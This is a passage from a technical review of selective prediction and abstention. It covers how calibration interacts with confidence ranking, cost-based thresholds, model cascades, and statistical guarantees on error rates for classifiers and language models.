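With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change how the maximum-probability score ranks predictions. The score depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Here are the ten invented predictions from the comment filter again, with a temperature of 1.5, which is close to the best fit for them.

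| Answer | Original score | Score at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| right | .99 | .96 |
| right | .98 | .93 |
| right | .97 | .91 |
| wrong | .95 | .88 |
| right | .93 | .85 |
| right | .90 | .81 |
| right | .85 | .76 |
| right | .80 | .72 |
| right | .70 | .64 |
| wrong | .60 | .57 |

Calibration lowers the average score from 86.7% to 80.2%, close to the filter's accuracy of 80%. But if the operator leaves the threshold at .75, the filter answers seven comments instead of eight. The dropped answer was correct, so selective risk rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Applying the same scaling to the threshold moves it from .75 to .675 and restores the original eight. The AUROC is still 0.69, and the risk-coverage curve is unchanged. An operator who calibrates a running system should therefore reset the threshold at the same time.

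Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the same holds for any correction that preserves the order of the scores. They also tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google language model, on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but did not improve the order of the scores. Combining five separately fine-tuned copies improved both the ECE and the order, because the copies provide information that a single model's score does not contain.

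With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs. The first has logits of −2, −3 and −3, so one label is ahead of two tied ones. The second has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3, so two labels are nearly tied and the third is far behind. At a temperature of 1, the first input scores 0.576 and the second 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they score 0.411 and 0.428, so the second now ranks higher. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top label to much weaker ones. The first input's score falls further because it has two such labels, while the second has only one.

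Such swaps can happen often when there are many labels, because two inputs swap places whenever their scores cross at any temperature between 1 and the chosen one. Rabanser and Papernot's argument that swaps are very rare because they require finely tuned logits therefore seems too strong. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested 84 image classifiers with 1,000 labels each. They rescaled the area under the risk-coverage curve so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 a random one. Ordinary temperature scaling improved the area from 0.44 to 0.35 for EfficientNet-V2-XL, but made it very slightly worse for VGG16, an older classifier.

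Choosing the temperature to minimise that area, instead of the usual loss, worked much better and lowered the area to 0.20 for EfficientNet-V2-XL. The paper's best confidence score for this classifier lowered it to 0.17 without using softmax. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides by a measure of their size, and takes the largest result. Before the change, no threshold could get the classifier's error rate down to 2%. Afterwards, it could answer 55% of the images at that error rate. However, with two labels the formula gives every input the same score, so it would be useless for the comment filter.

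The classifiers that gained most tended to be underconfident, although most calibration research is about overconfidence. Ordinary temperature scaling gave the best calibration but only slightly improved the ranking of predictions by confidence, while one of the best methods for improving the ranking sometimes made calibration worse. A developer who wants a model to abstain more accurately should therefore tune directly for accurate abstention.

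### Calibration methods that damage the order

Some corrections produce ties. Histogram binning, for example, sorts predictions into groups by score and replaces each score with its group's accuracy. Suppose the filter's six predictions scored .90 or higher form one group and the other four form another. The new scores are .83 and .75, and the ECE on these ten predictions drops to zero. But the AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.56, counting a tie as half a success, and the filter can now answer only six comments or all ten. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that histogram binning also lowered the AUROC of real classifiers.

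Calibration methods that change the training can do more damage, which no later choice of threshold can repair. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several of these methods on image classifiers in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. Label smoothing trains a model towards a probability such as 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1. Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

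| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 90.76 | 86.93 | 81.89 |
| WideResNet | 93.24 | 91.18 | 85.30 |
| DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.17 | 84.45 |
| ConvMixer | 92.02 | 90.25 | 86.01 |

For ResNet110, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.1 points to 3.0 but also lowered the AUROC by nearly 4 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that methods like mixup often reduce overconfidence just by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy. That lowers the confidence of right answers too, so the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more. The harm varies by method and dataset. Focal loss reduced ResNet110's ECE to 1.6 points and left its AUROC almost unchanged, and on a similar dataset with 100 categories, mixup and label smoothing lowered the AUROC by less.

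*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* also tested temperature scaling, which did slightly worse than no correction. Even a temperature chosen on the test data brought only a negligible improvement.

In reply to these results, *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that calibration can help detect errors in certain tasks with the right technique. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) returned to the original question and again found that many popular calibration methods do more harm than good, including some that only rescale the scores after training. Cattelan and Silva's results suggest that both positions are partly right, since the same correction helped some classifiers and slightly hurt others. It is safest to measure the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve before and after calibrating.

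Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. For text, Desai and Durrett found that label smoothing cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9 points to 2.1, but raised it from 1.8 to 8.8 on data similar to the training set. They measured accuracy and calibration but not how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, so their results don't show whether label smoothing also makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot.

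### Working out a threshold from costs

An operator who knows the costs of errors and of abstaining can use a calibrated score to decide when to abstain. Suppose publishing a wrong label costs 1 unit and sending a comment to a human moderator costs 0.25. If the filter's answer has a probability p of being right, publishing it costs 1 − p on average, which is cheaper than the moderator only if p is above 0.75. In general, if an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d, the system should abstain when p is below 1 − d. This is known as Chow's rule, from 1970. With two labels the score is never below 0.5, so if d is more than 0.5 the filter should never abstain.

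Chow's rule requires no trial and error, but the scores must be true probabilities. If answers scored 0.80 are right only 70% of the time, the average loss from publishing them is 0.30, and the filter should have sent them to the moderator. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) therefore calibrates its scores before applying the rule to a system that turns clinical questions into database queries.

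The score has to be accurate near the threshold, and a low ECE does not guarantee that. In the ten-comment example, the original scores lead to one error and two referrals at a threshold of .75, for a total cost of 1.50. Temperature scaling adds a third referral and raises the cost to 1.75. The six highest scores were too high, but the lowest four already averaged 74% against an accuracy of 75%. Temperature scaling lowered all ten, so the lowest four now average 67%. Ten predictions are too few to prove much, but Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* that a correction with only one adjustable number can reduce calibration error overall while increasing it for part of the data.

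Calibration also requires labelled examples, and an operator who has them could instead choose the threshold with the lowest total loss on those examples. That is simpler if the loss for each outcome is fixed. Calibration is more useful if the losses change or differ between inputs. For example, a website might consider missing a threat far worse than missing a mild insult, and with a calibrated score it could set the right threshold for each.

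Researchers have recently started to put such costs into the instructions or the scoring for language models. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the required confidence. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. On average, answering scores at least as well as abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is at least t, so this is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and that mistakes lose 3 points.

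*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scheme. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper notes that this rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it estimates its chance of success accurately. The model may also apply the rule badly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a language model abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but did so more than its calibrated confidence justified.

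### When a person reads the number

A moderator who sees "toxic, 90%" will probably assume that nine in ten such labels are right. If the true figure is 70%, the moderator will check too few of them. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who has to treat a 30% chance of disease differently from a 1% chance and so needs more than a yes or no.

Abstaining to make scores trustworthy can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to two groups of predictions, one of which is right 99% of the time and the other 70%. A system that abstains to reduce errors should keep the first group, while one that abstains to make its scores trustworthy should keep the second, because its accuracy matches the score. Zollo and colleagues train the component that decides when to abstain together with the one that rescales the scores, so the system can reject inputs whose scores are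 hard to correct. On medical images and other image-classification tasks, this gave lower calibration error than abstaining or rescaling alone. They accept that the method can reduce accuracy somewhat, a trade-off that makes sense only if somebody will use the probabilities.

### Comparing the scores of two models

A system that chooses between two models by comparing their scores has to put those scores on the same scale. Suppose that on some group of questions a small model reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, while a large model reports 85% and is right 85% of the time. A system using the raw scores would choose the small model, although the large model's accuracy is 15 percentage points higher.

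Hao and colleagues built a cascade on this idea, mainly using Meta's LLaMA models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They calibrated on half of each dataset's held-out questions and tested on the other half. On MMLU, the large set of exam questions, calibration roughly halved the small model's ECE on the test half, from 18.3 points to 9.0, so its scores were still off by 9 points on average.

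Their routing rule has four steps.

1. Calibrate both models and run them on the calibration half.
2. Sort those questions by the small model's score and divide them into groups of equal size.
3. In each group, subtract the small model's average score from the large model's. The result estimates how much the large model would help.
4. Let the small model answer new questions that fall into the groups with the smallest difference, and pass the rest to the large model. The number of groups left to the small model sets the balance between cost and accuracy.

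Hao and colleagues compared this rule with the same rule applied to uncalibrated scores. The calibrated version was more accurate whatever share of questions went to the small model, on all five language datasets: MMLU, two sets of programming tasks, school mathematics and school science. They show this only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The figures given for different calibration methods are the share of the accuracy difference between the small and large models that the cascade recovers, averaged over all rates of passing questions to the large model. Passing questions on at random scores 0.5.

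| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7013 | 0.7013 | 0.7006 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.6772 | 0.6897 | 0.6609 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.7593 | 0.7496 | 0.7489 |

The three methods are almost equal on MMLU and differ by at most 0.03 elsewhere. All three beat a trained router from earlier work, whose best scores on the same datasets were 0.55, 0.59 and 0.62.

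The choice may matter so little because of the rule's design. When a new question arrives, the large model has not run yet, so the decision depends only on the small model's score. A correction that preserves the order of those scores leaves every question in the same group, so such a correction can only change which groups go to the small model first. If the large model's advantage shrinks steadily as the small model grows more confident, the rule is equivalent to a threshold on the small model's score, and calibration changes nothing. On the image dataset ImageNet, calibrated and uncalibrated routing performed almost identically, which Hao and colleagues attribute to a small model that was already well calibrated.

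A developer could also skip calibration here. The labelled examples show how often each model is right in each group, so the developer could rank the groups by the actual difference in accuracy between the models. Hao and colleagues define this difference but use confidence for routing.

They also combined models of similar strength, and LLaMA-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B did better together on MMLU than either did alone. One of their image results is hard to believe. They report that two classifiers with an accuracy of about 82% each reached up to 90% together, which would mean avoiding more than 40% of the errors. The two strongest classifiers they tested reached only 90.1% together on the same dataset.

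The scores were also used to find mislabelled test images, by looking for cases where two confident models both disagreed with the given label. After these images were removed, the accuracy of the strongest pair rose to 96.3%. But human checkers confirmed only about two-thirds of the label errors that this method reported and an older method did not, so part of the rise may come from dropping correctly labelled images that the models got wrong.

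The cascade also got worse when the images were corrupted. It recovered 0.80 of the accuracy difference on clean ImageNet images, but under the strongest corruption it recovered 0.64 with random noise, 0.60 with motion blur and 0.54 with fog. Hao and colleagues describe these results as well above random routing, but the advantage in fog is small.

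## How many errors does abstaining remove?

Withholding answers at random removes some errors. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it withholds 20 answers at random, about 8 of them will be wrong, but the error rate on the other 80 (the selective risk) stays at about 40%. If it withholds the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores and 18 of those are wrong, 22 errors remain among 80 answers, and the selective risk falls to 27.5%. A confidence score only helps if using it removes more errors than withholding the same number of answers at random.

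### BERT in 2022

Varshney and colleagues tested whether any other method catches more errors than the maximum-probability score. They tried label smoothing, Monte Carlo dropout and calibrators, all with BERT-base. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model 10 or 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and combines the predictions. A calibrator is a separate model trained on held-out examples to predict whether the main model's answer is right. Some of their calibrators used only a few features, such as input length, the predicted label and the label probabilities. Another was a second BERT-base that took the text itself as input.

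The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, in percent, on test data from the same source as the training data. Lower values are better. The first three datasets are for natural language inference. QQP and MRPC are for spotting duplicate questions or sentences, and SQuAD is for finding answers in a passage.

| Dataset | Maximum probability | Dropout, 30 runs | Feature calibrator | Text calibrator |
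|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.57 | 7.02 |
| MNLI | 5.47 | 4.92 | 5.16 | 13.51 |
| DNLI | 7.36 | 6.69 | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| QQP | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.04 | 4.21 |
| MRPC | 6.13 | 5.35 | 6.17 | 13.35 |
| SQuAD | 6.71 | 6.00 | 6.15 | 14.72 |

Dropout helped on all six datasets, but by less than 0.8 points each time, and it took 30 times the computation. The one large gain was on DNLI, where the feature calibrator nearly halved the area. On that dataset, BERT was right 94% of the time when it predicted "entailment" but only 76% of the time when it predicted "neutral", so the predicted label helped indicate which predictions were likely to be wrong. An operator can check for such differences by counting the errors for each predicted label.

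On data from other sources, most of the gains were negligible. The clearest exception was dropout, which lowered the area from 31.7% to 23.6% for the duplicate-question model. The alternatives usually did slightly worse than the plain score on adversarial test sets, which are written to exploit known weaknesses of such models. Varshney and colleagues' detailed results include a few small improvements on these sets, such as from 33.7% to 33.1% for dropout on question answering, although they write that all the alternatives did worse.

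The plain score also did poorly on the adversarial sets. The duplicate-question model had an area of 60.9% there, which means that, averaged over all coverage levels, most of the answers it released were wrong, even though the task has only two labels.

### What LM-TOAST gained

A year later, Chen and colleagues reported that, on all eight datasets they tested, LM-TOAST let a classifier answer more inputs while staying above a required accuracy.

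| Test dataset | Required accuracy | Coverage, plain score | Coverage, LM-TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95% | 89.82% | 91.27% |
| SST-5 | 95% | 21.37% | 23.52% |
| SemEval | 85% | 18.40% | 24.25% |
| Civil Comments | 95% | 84.71% | 88.03% |
| Hate Speech | 95% | 10.46% | 18.83% |
| Implicit Hate | 95% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| MNLI | 95% | 69.63% | 71.74% |
| HANS | 60% | 62.45% | 79.46% |

The gain lets the filter label about 2,000 more of the 60,000 test comments in Civil Comments at the same error rate, and about 1,300 more of the 91,606 Amazon reviews. On Implicit Hate, a set of tweets whose hostility is mostly indirect, neither score is useful at 95% accuracy, since even LM-TOAST labels only about 34 of 21,479 tweets.

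The large gain on HANS is less reliable than it looks. Temperature scaling had the same AUROC there as the plain score, 51.14, but its coverage was zero. When a score barely ranks right answers above wrong ones, the risk-coverage curve is almost flat, and a tiny change can reduce coverage from most of the dataset to zero. All these figures are also the maximum possible coverage on the test data, but an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the correct labels.

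Their "AUROCrisk" column is in effect 100 minus the AUROC, so it cannot be compared with the areas that Varshney and colleagues report. On Amazon, its value for the plain score is 14.20, but that classifier can answer almost 90% of the reviews with an error rate of 5%, so its average selective risk must be much lower than 14.20%.

### Why one text-based calibrator failed and another helped

LM-TOAST's true-or-false question is similar to Varshney and colleagues' text calibrator, which did poorly, more than doubling the area under the curve on five of six datasets. They suggest that the texts a model gets right look too similar to those it gets wrong, and that a calibrator also needs the predicted label and the probabilities as inputs. Chen and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, because their model did nearly as well from the text alone.

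Class balance is a more likely explanation. Varshney and colleagues don't mention correcting for the shortage of wrong predictions among the held-out examples, and without its balancing step, LM-TOAST also fell below the plain score on Amazon. The amount of data may matter too, since LM-TOAST draws its examples from the whole training set.

The models also differed. One study trained a separate BERT, and the other trained T5 on both tasks together. Chen and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found no obvious difference between separate and joint training.

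The pilot experiments suggest that the true-or-false score is sensitive to the training recipe. Even with plenty of spare labelled data, its AUROC on SST-5 was 61.95, well below the plain score's 79.14 in the main experiments. It was lower than the plain score on five of the nine datasets. The comparison is rough because the training runs differed, and nobody has varied one factor at a time to find out which one determines the result.

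### Asking a newer model to check its answer

In May 2026, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested P(True), a model's own judgement of its answer, as a score for deciding when to abstain. The baselines were the average and the product of the answer's token probabilities. The table shows Qwen-7B's selective risk on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

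| Score | ARC, 80% coverage | ARC, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| P(True) | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Product likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

The model got 39.8% of the ARC questions wrong when it chose answers by average likelihood and answered every question. About 90% of the answers withheld using P(True) were wrong, compared with about 50% of those withheld using average likelihood. The latter is only slightly better than withholding answers at random, where about 40% would be wrong.

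The product did even better at 80% coverage, although it ranked its answers less well than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.753 against 0.886. It did better because it is also used to choose the answer, and the answers chosen this way were more accurate before any abstention. On TruthfulQA, the product was better than P(True) at both coverage levels. The paper suggests, only as an interpretation, that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a false statement that is fluently worded.

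The performance of P(True) also varied a lot between models. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.463 on ARC, slightly worse than guessing. With the smaller Qwen-1.5B, it had an AUROC of 0.620 or 0.548 on TruthfulQA, depending on how the prompt phrased the question. A developer should compare P(True) with the product likelihood before using it, since the product likelihood doesn't require a second run of the model.

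Using a separate model to check answers can also fail. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to split scientific claims and questions into simple conditions. A small inference model then compared each condition with the evidence, and the strength of its verdicts was the confidence score. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding the least confident 20% of answers slightly raised the error rate for all six models, from 65.0% to 65.6% for GPT-5.2. Abstaining helped only at lower coverage, although the paper's abstract says it substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage.

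Risk did fall on their other dataset, SciFact, but that result is hard to interpret. A version of the system that skipped the evidence check and gave every claim the same noncommittal answer was 100% accurate, which implies that every test claim had that label.

### Stopping an answer halfway

A model that reasons step by step can abstain before it finishes, which also saves computation. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to estimate, after every token, the probability that the final answer will be right. They labelled every token in a training answer according to whether the finished answer was correct. Generation stops as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold.

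On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 43% right when it answered everything. When the probe withheld 90% of the answers, 91% of the remaining ones were right, compared with 75% for the best baseline. But the probe also withheld most of the correct answers, leaving about 9 of the original 43 per 100 problems.

The baselines all decided whether to abstain either before the first token or at one fixed point in the answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probe detects as many errors as a score computed on the finished text. The probe transferred well between OlympiadBench and a set of school mathematics problems, and beat the baselines in both directions.

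Davidov and colleagues also used it to avoid toxic text. It removed every toxic response from the test by stopping 30% of the responses, while the best baseline had to stop 60%.

### Does training a model to abstain help?

A developer can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Models trained this way make fewer errors, but the training changes their answers as well as their decisions about when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) separated the two effects.

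They first had to make the comparison fair. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers overall and the second gives more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at abstaining. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the coverage of each trained model, set a threshold on the original model's confidence score to give the same coverage, and compared the error rates. They then split the selective risk r into parts:

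r = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here c is the coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. A is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so A is zero for a threshold.

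On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, reported results imply that the original Qwen2.5-7B model gets about 40 of 100 questions wrong. TruthRL answers 73 and withholds 27. A threshold at the same coverage withholds 27 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors among 73 answers, a risk of 22%. TruthRL's abstentions also remove about 24 errors, but it corrects four or five more answers than it makes wrong, which leaves 12 errors and a risk of 16%.

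The confidence score in this example is based on semantic entropy. The model answers the question ten more times, a program groups answers with the same meaning, and the score is high if most answers fall into one group. The table shows averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

| Method | Withheld answers that were wrong (D) | Net gain from better answers (A) |
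|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average token probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

TruthRL is no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold, so its whole advantage comes from better answers. It chooses much better than the score in the table that takes the least compute, and does so without generating ten extra answers. One weakness of D is that it counts an abstention as good if the original model was wrong, even if the trained model would have answered correctly. According to Zhang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues reported a similar pattern for ordinary classifiers in 2023, where gains from learning to reject inputs could come from a stronger classifier.

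If the gain comes from better answers, a developer could train only for accuracy and use a confidence threshold to decide when the model abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this, using a probe on the model's activations to score confidence. The table gives the average risk at each trained method's coverage. R-Tuning is a supervised method that teaches a model to say with its answer whether it is sure, and UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

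| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Original model plus probe | Accuracy training plus probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO do worse than even a threshold on the untrained model. Accuracy training plus a probe does about as well as TruthRL. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for abstaining, its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons and averaged 1.5 points lower. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model tested, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower. Adding a probe to TruthRL sometimes gave the lowest risk at low coverage, so training to abstain may still help.

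The clearer benefit of the threshold is that an operator can change it at any time, whereas a model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage. Changing the training reward is a less reliable way to adjust coverage. In most cases, the coverage of the three TruthRL versions differed by less than 5 percentage points. In another test, raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and raising it further had little consistent effect.

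Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. Refitting a probe after training largely avoided this loss.

### Training a separate selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also from October 2026, likewise got its clearest gains from choosing which answers to release. It compared reinforcement learning with a learned selector, using Qwen3-14B. The selector is a small add-on to the same model. It reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. The researchers trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The baseline was the model's own P(True), calibrated on 500 other questions. Both systems released an answer if its score was above the required confidence, 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in the other.

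Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The gain in coverage came almost entirely from the 0.85 threshold, where the baseline released only 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector released 20.9%. The comparison is cleaner at 0.65, where both answered about 40% of the questions. The selector's risk there was 16.2% and the baseline's was 23.0%, so for every 100 questions asked, the selector gave between six and seven wrong answers and the baseline gave about nine.

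Fitting a new correction to P(True) with the selector's 8,000 labels brought no improvement, so the gain came from what the selector learned about questions and answers. The selector is a text-based calibrator much like the one that failed with BERT in 2022, but it is built on a far larger model and takes the proposed answer as input. Its training examples were probably also much better balanced between right and wrong answers, because Qwen3-14B gets many of these questions wrong.

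On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the selector ranked answers better but still released too many wrong ones. The AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.787, but at the 0.65 threshold 45.7% of the released answers were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. Under the scoring rule, the system would have scored higher by never answering. The selector was calibrated on TriviaQA, and that calibration did not fit the new questions. Part of the shortfall may be due to strict grading, which counted some correct answers as wrong because their wording differed from the reference, but the selector's score was still slightly negative after a partial human review.

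The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. The researchers trained four variants three times each, and the differences between variants changed direction from one run to the next. The reward may be one cause, because it subtracts the required confidence from the score of every answer, right or wrong. Training compares several responses to the same question, so if all of them are answers, the subtraction cancels out and the model learns nothing about when to abstain. The reinforcement learning also used only 504 questions, so the study is weak evidence against training models to abstain. It is better evidence that selectors take little time to train, since three selectors took under 2 hours and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24.

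### Questions that have no right answer

All these experiments deal with answers that are likely to be wrong. A model should also abstain when the question has no good answer, for example because it leaves out necessary information or rests on a false assumption. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include such questions, along with subjective and outdated ones. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers train reasoning models on most directly.

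Two months later, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) investigated the cause and found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but still answer unsolvable ones instead of abstaining. It also proposed a method to improve abstention. If the information is present in the activations, a probe might detect unanswerable questions that the model's written answer does not flag. The probes described above were trained on questions that have right answers, so a developer would have to add unanswerable questions to the training data and test performance on them separately. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure may not hold for current ones.

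## What error rate can a threshold guarantee, and for whom?

A threshold's error rate on labelled test examples can be lower than its error rate on future inputs. Suppose the comment filter answers 40 held-out comments and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 2.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 8% would do at least that well about one time in six. To allow for such luck, the operator can choose a threshold with a guarantee, such as "at most 5% errors among answered inputs, with 95% confidence".

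The 95% refers to the random draw of the held-out examples. If many operators each collected their own examples and followed the same procedure, at most one in twenty should get a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%.

### From held-out examples to a guarantee

The procedure needs labelled examples that the model did not train on.

1. Choose some candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, count the held-out examples that score above it and the errors among them.
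3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Make the bound stricter to allow for having tried several thresholds.
5. Take the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none passes, the system has to abstain on everything.

If the model makes k errors on m accepted examples, the upper bound b is the solution of

sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

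Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m, and δ is the chance of failure that the operator accepts, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. Statisticians call the solution for b the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper.

With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^m = δ. For a single threshold fixed in advance, a 5% bound at 95% confidence requires 0.95^m to be at most 0.05. Since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048, the operator needs 59 accepted examples if none is an error, and more with each error.

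| Errors among accepted examples | Accepted examples needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |

The ten invented comments from earlier are far too few to guarantee a low error rate. The three highest-scoring answers were all right, but that only puts the true error rate below 63%, at 95% confidence.

Trying several thresholds on the same examples makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the number of error-free examples needed rises from 59 to 104, and with a hundred it rises to 149, so the correction requires fairly few extra examples.

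*COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) avoids the correction by testing thresholds in order, from the strictest to the most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. It can pick a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by luck, which has probability at most δ. The sequence must start at a threshold that accepts enough examples, because with a 5% limit any threshold that accepts fewer than 59 fails automatically.

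Salem and colleagues take the most permissive of 100 thresholds without either precaution. They aim to keep the error rate at or below 10% with 95% confidence, but the measured rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of 500 random splits of the data, depending on the model. They attribute this to the small held-out set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a set of any size, so the uncorrected search is a more likely cause. Chance in the test half may also contribute, since a system with a true error rate of 9% will sometimes get more than 10% of a few hundred questions wrong.

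### From image classifiers to language models

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this bound to the maximum-probability score of image classifiers. The method finds the threshold by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of scores, so 5,000 examples require 13 tests. The network got about 6.5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs wrong when it classified all of them. With the error rate limited to 1% at 99.9% confidence, it classified 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

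*Learn then Test* (2021) extended this kind of testing to other measures of error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) instead guarantees that the average loss stays within a limit. If the loss is 1 when the filter publishes a wrong label and 0 otherwise, then with 99 held-out comments and a limit of 5%, (errors + 1)/100 must be at most 0.05. The filter may therefore publish up to four wrong labels on the held-out comments. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is over both the held-out examples and the new input. An operator with an unlucky held-out set may therefore have an error rate above the limit, and the theorem doesn't give the probability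 of this.

This loss also counts errors as a share of all comments. If the filter answers only 20 of 100 comments and gets four wrong, the errors are 4% of all comments but 20% of its answers. The theorem doesn't directly cover the error rate among answers, called selective risk, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk can rise, as it did in the ten-comment table.

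*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two earlier repairs. One replaces each example's loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, which keeps the guarantee but makes the system more cautious than necessary. The other applies a similar correction to the average loss, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many held-out examples. To keep its method simple, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also gives a guarantee that holds only in that limit. It mentions LEC, a recent method that controls the error rate among answers less conservatively than an upper bound does and extends to systems with several models.

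Conformal prediction, an older related method, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. This guarantee covers all inputs together, so the error rate can be higher than 5% among the inputs that get only one label. Suppose the filter returns both labels for 60 of 100 comments and a single label for the other 40, and five of those single labels are wrong. The sets contain the right label 95% of the time, but if the filter answers only when the set has one label, 12.5% of its answers are wrong. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) notes that its guarantee likewise doesn't hold separately for each set size or medical subject.

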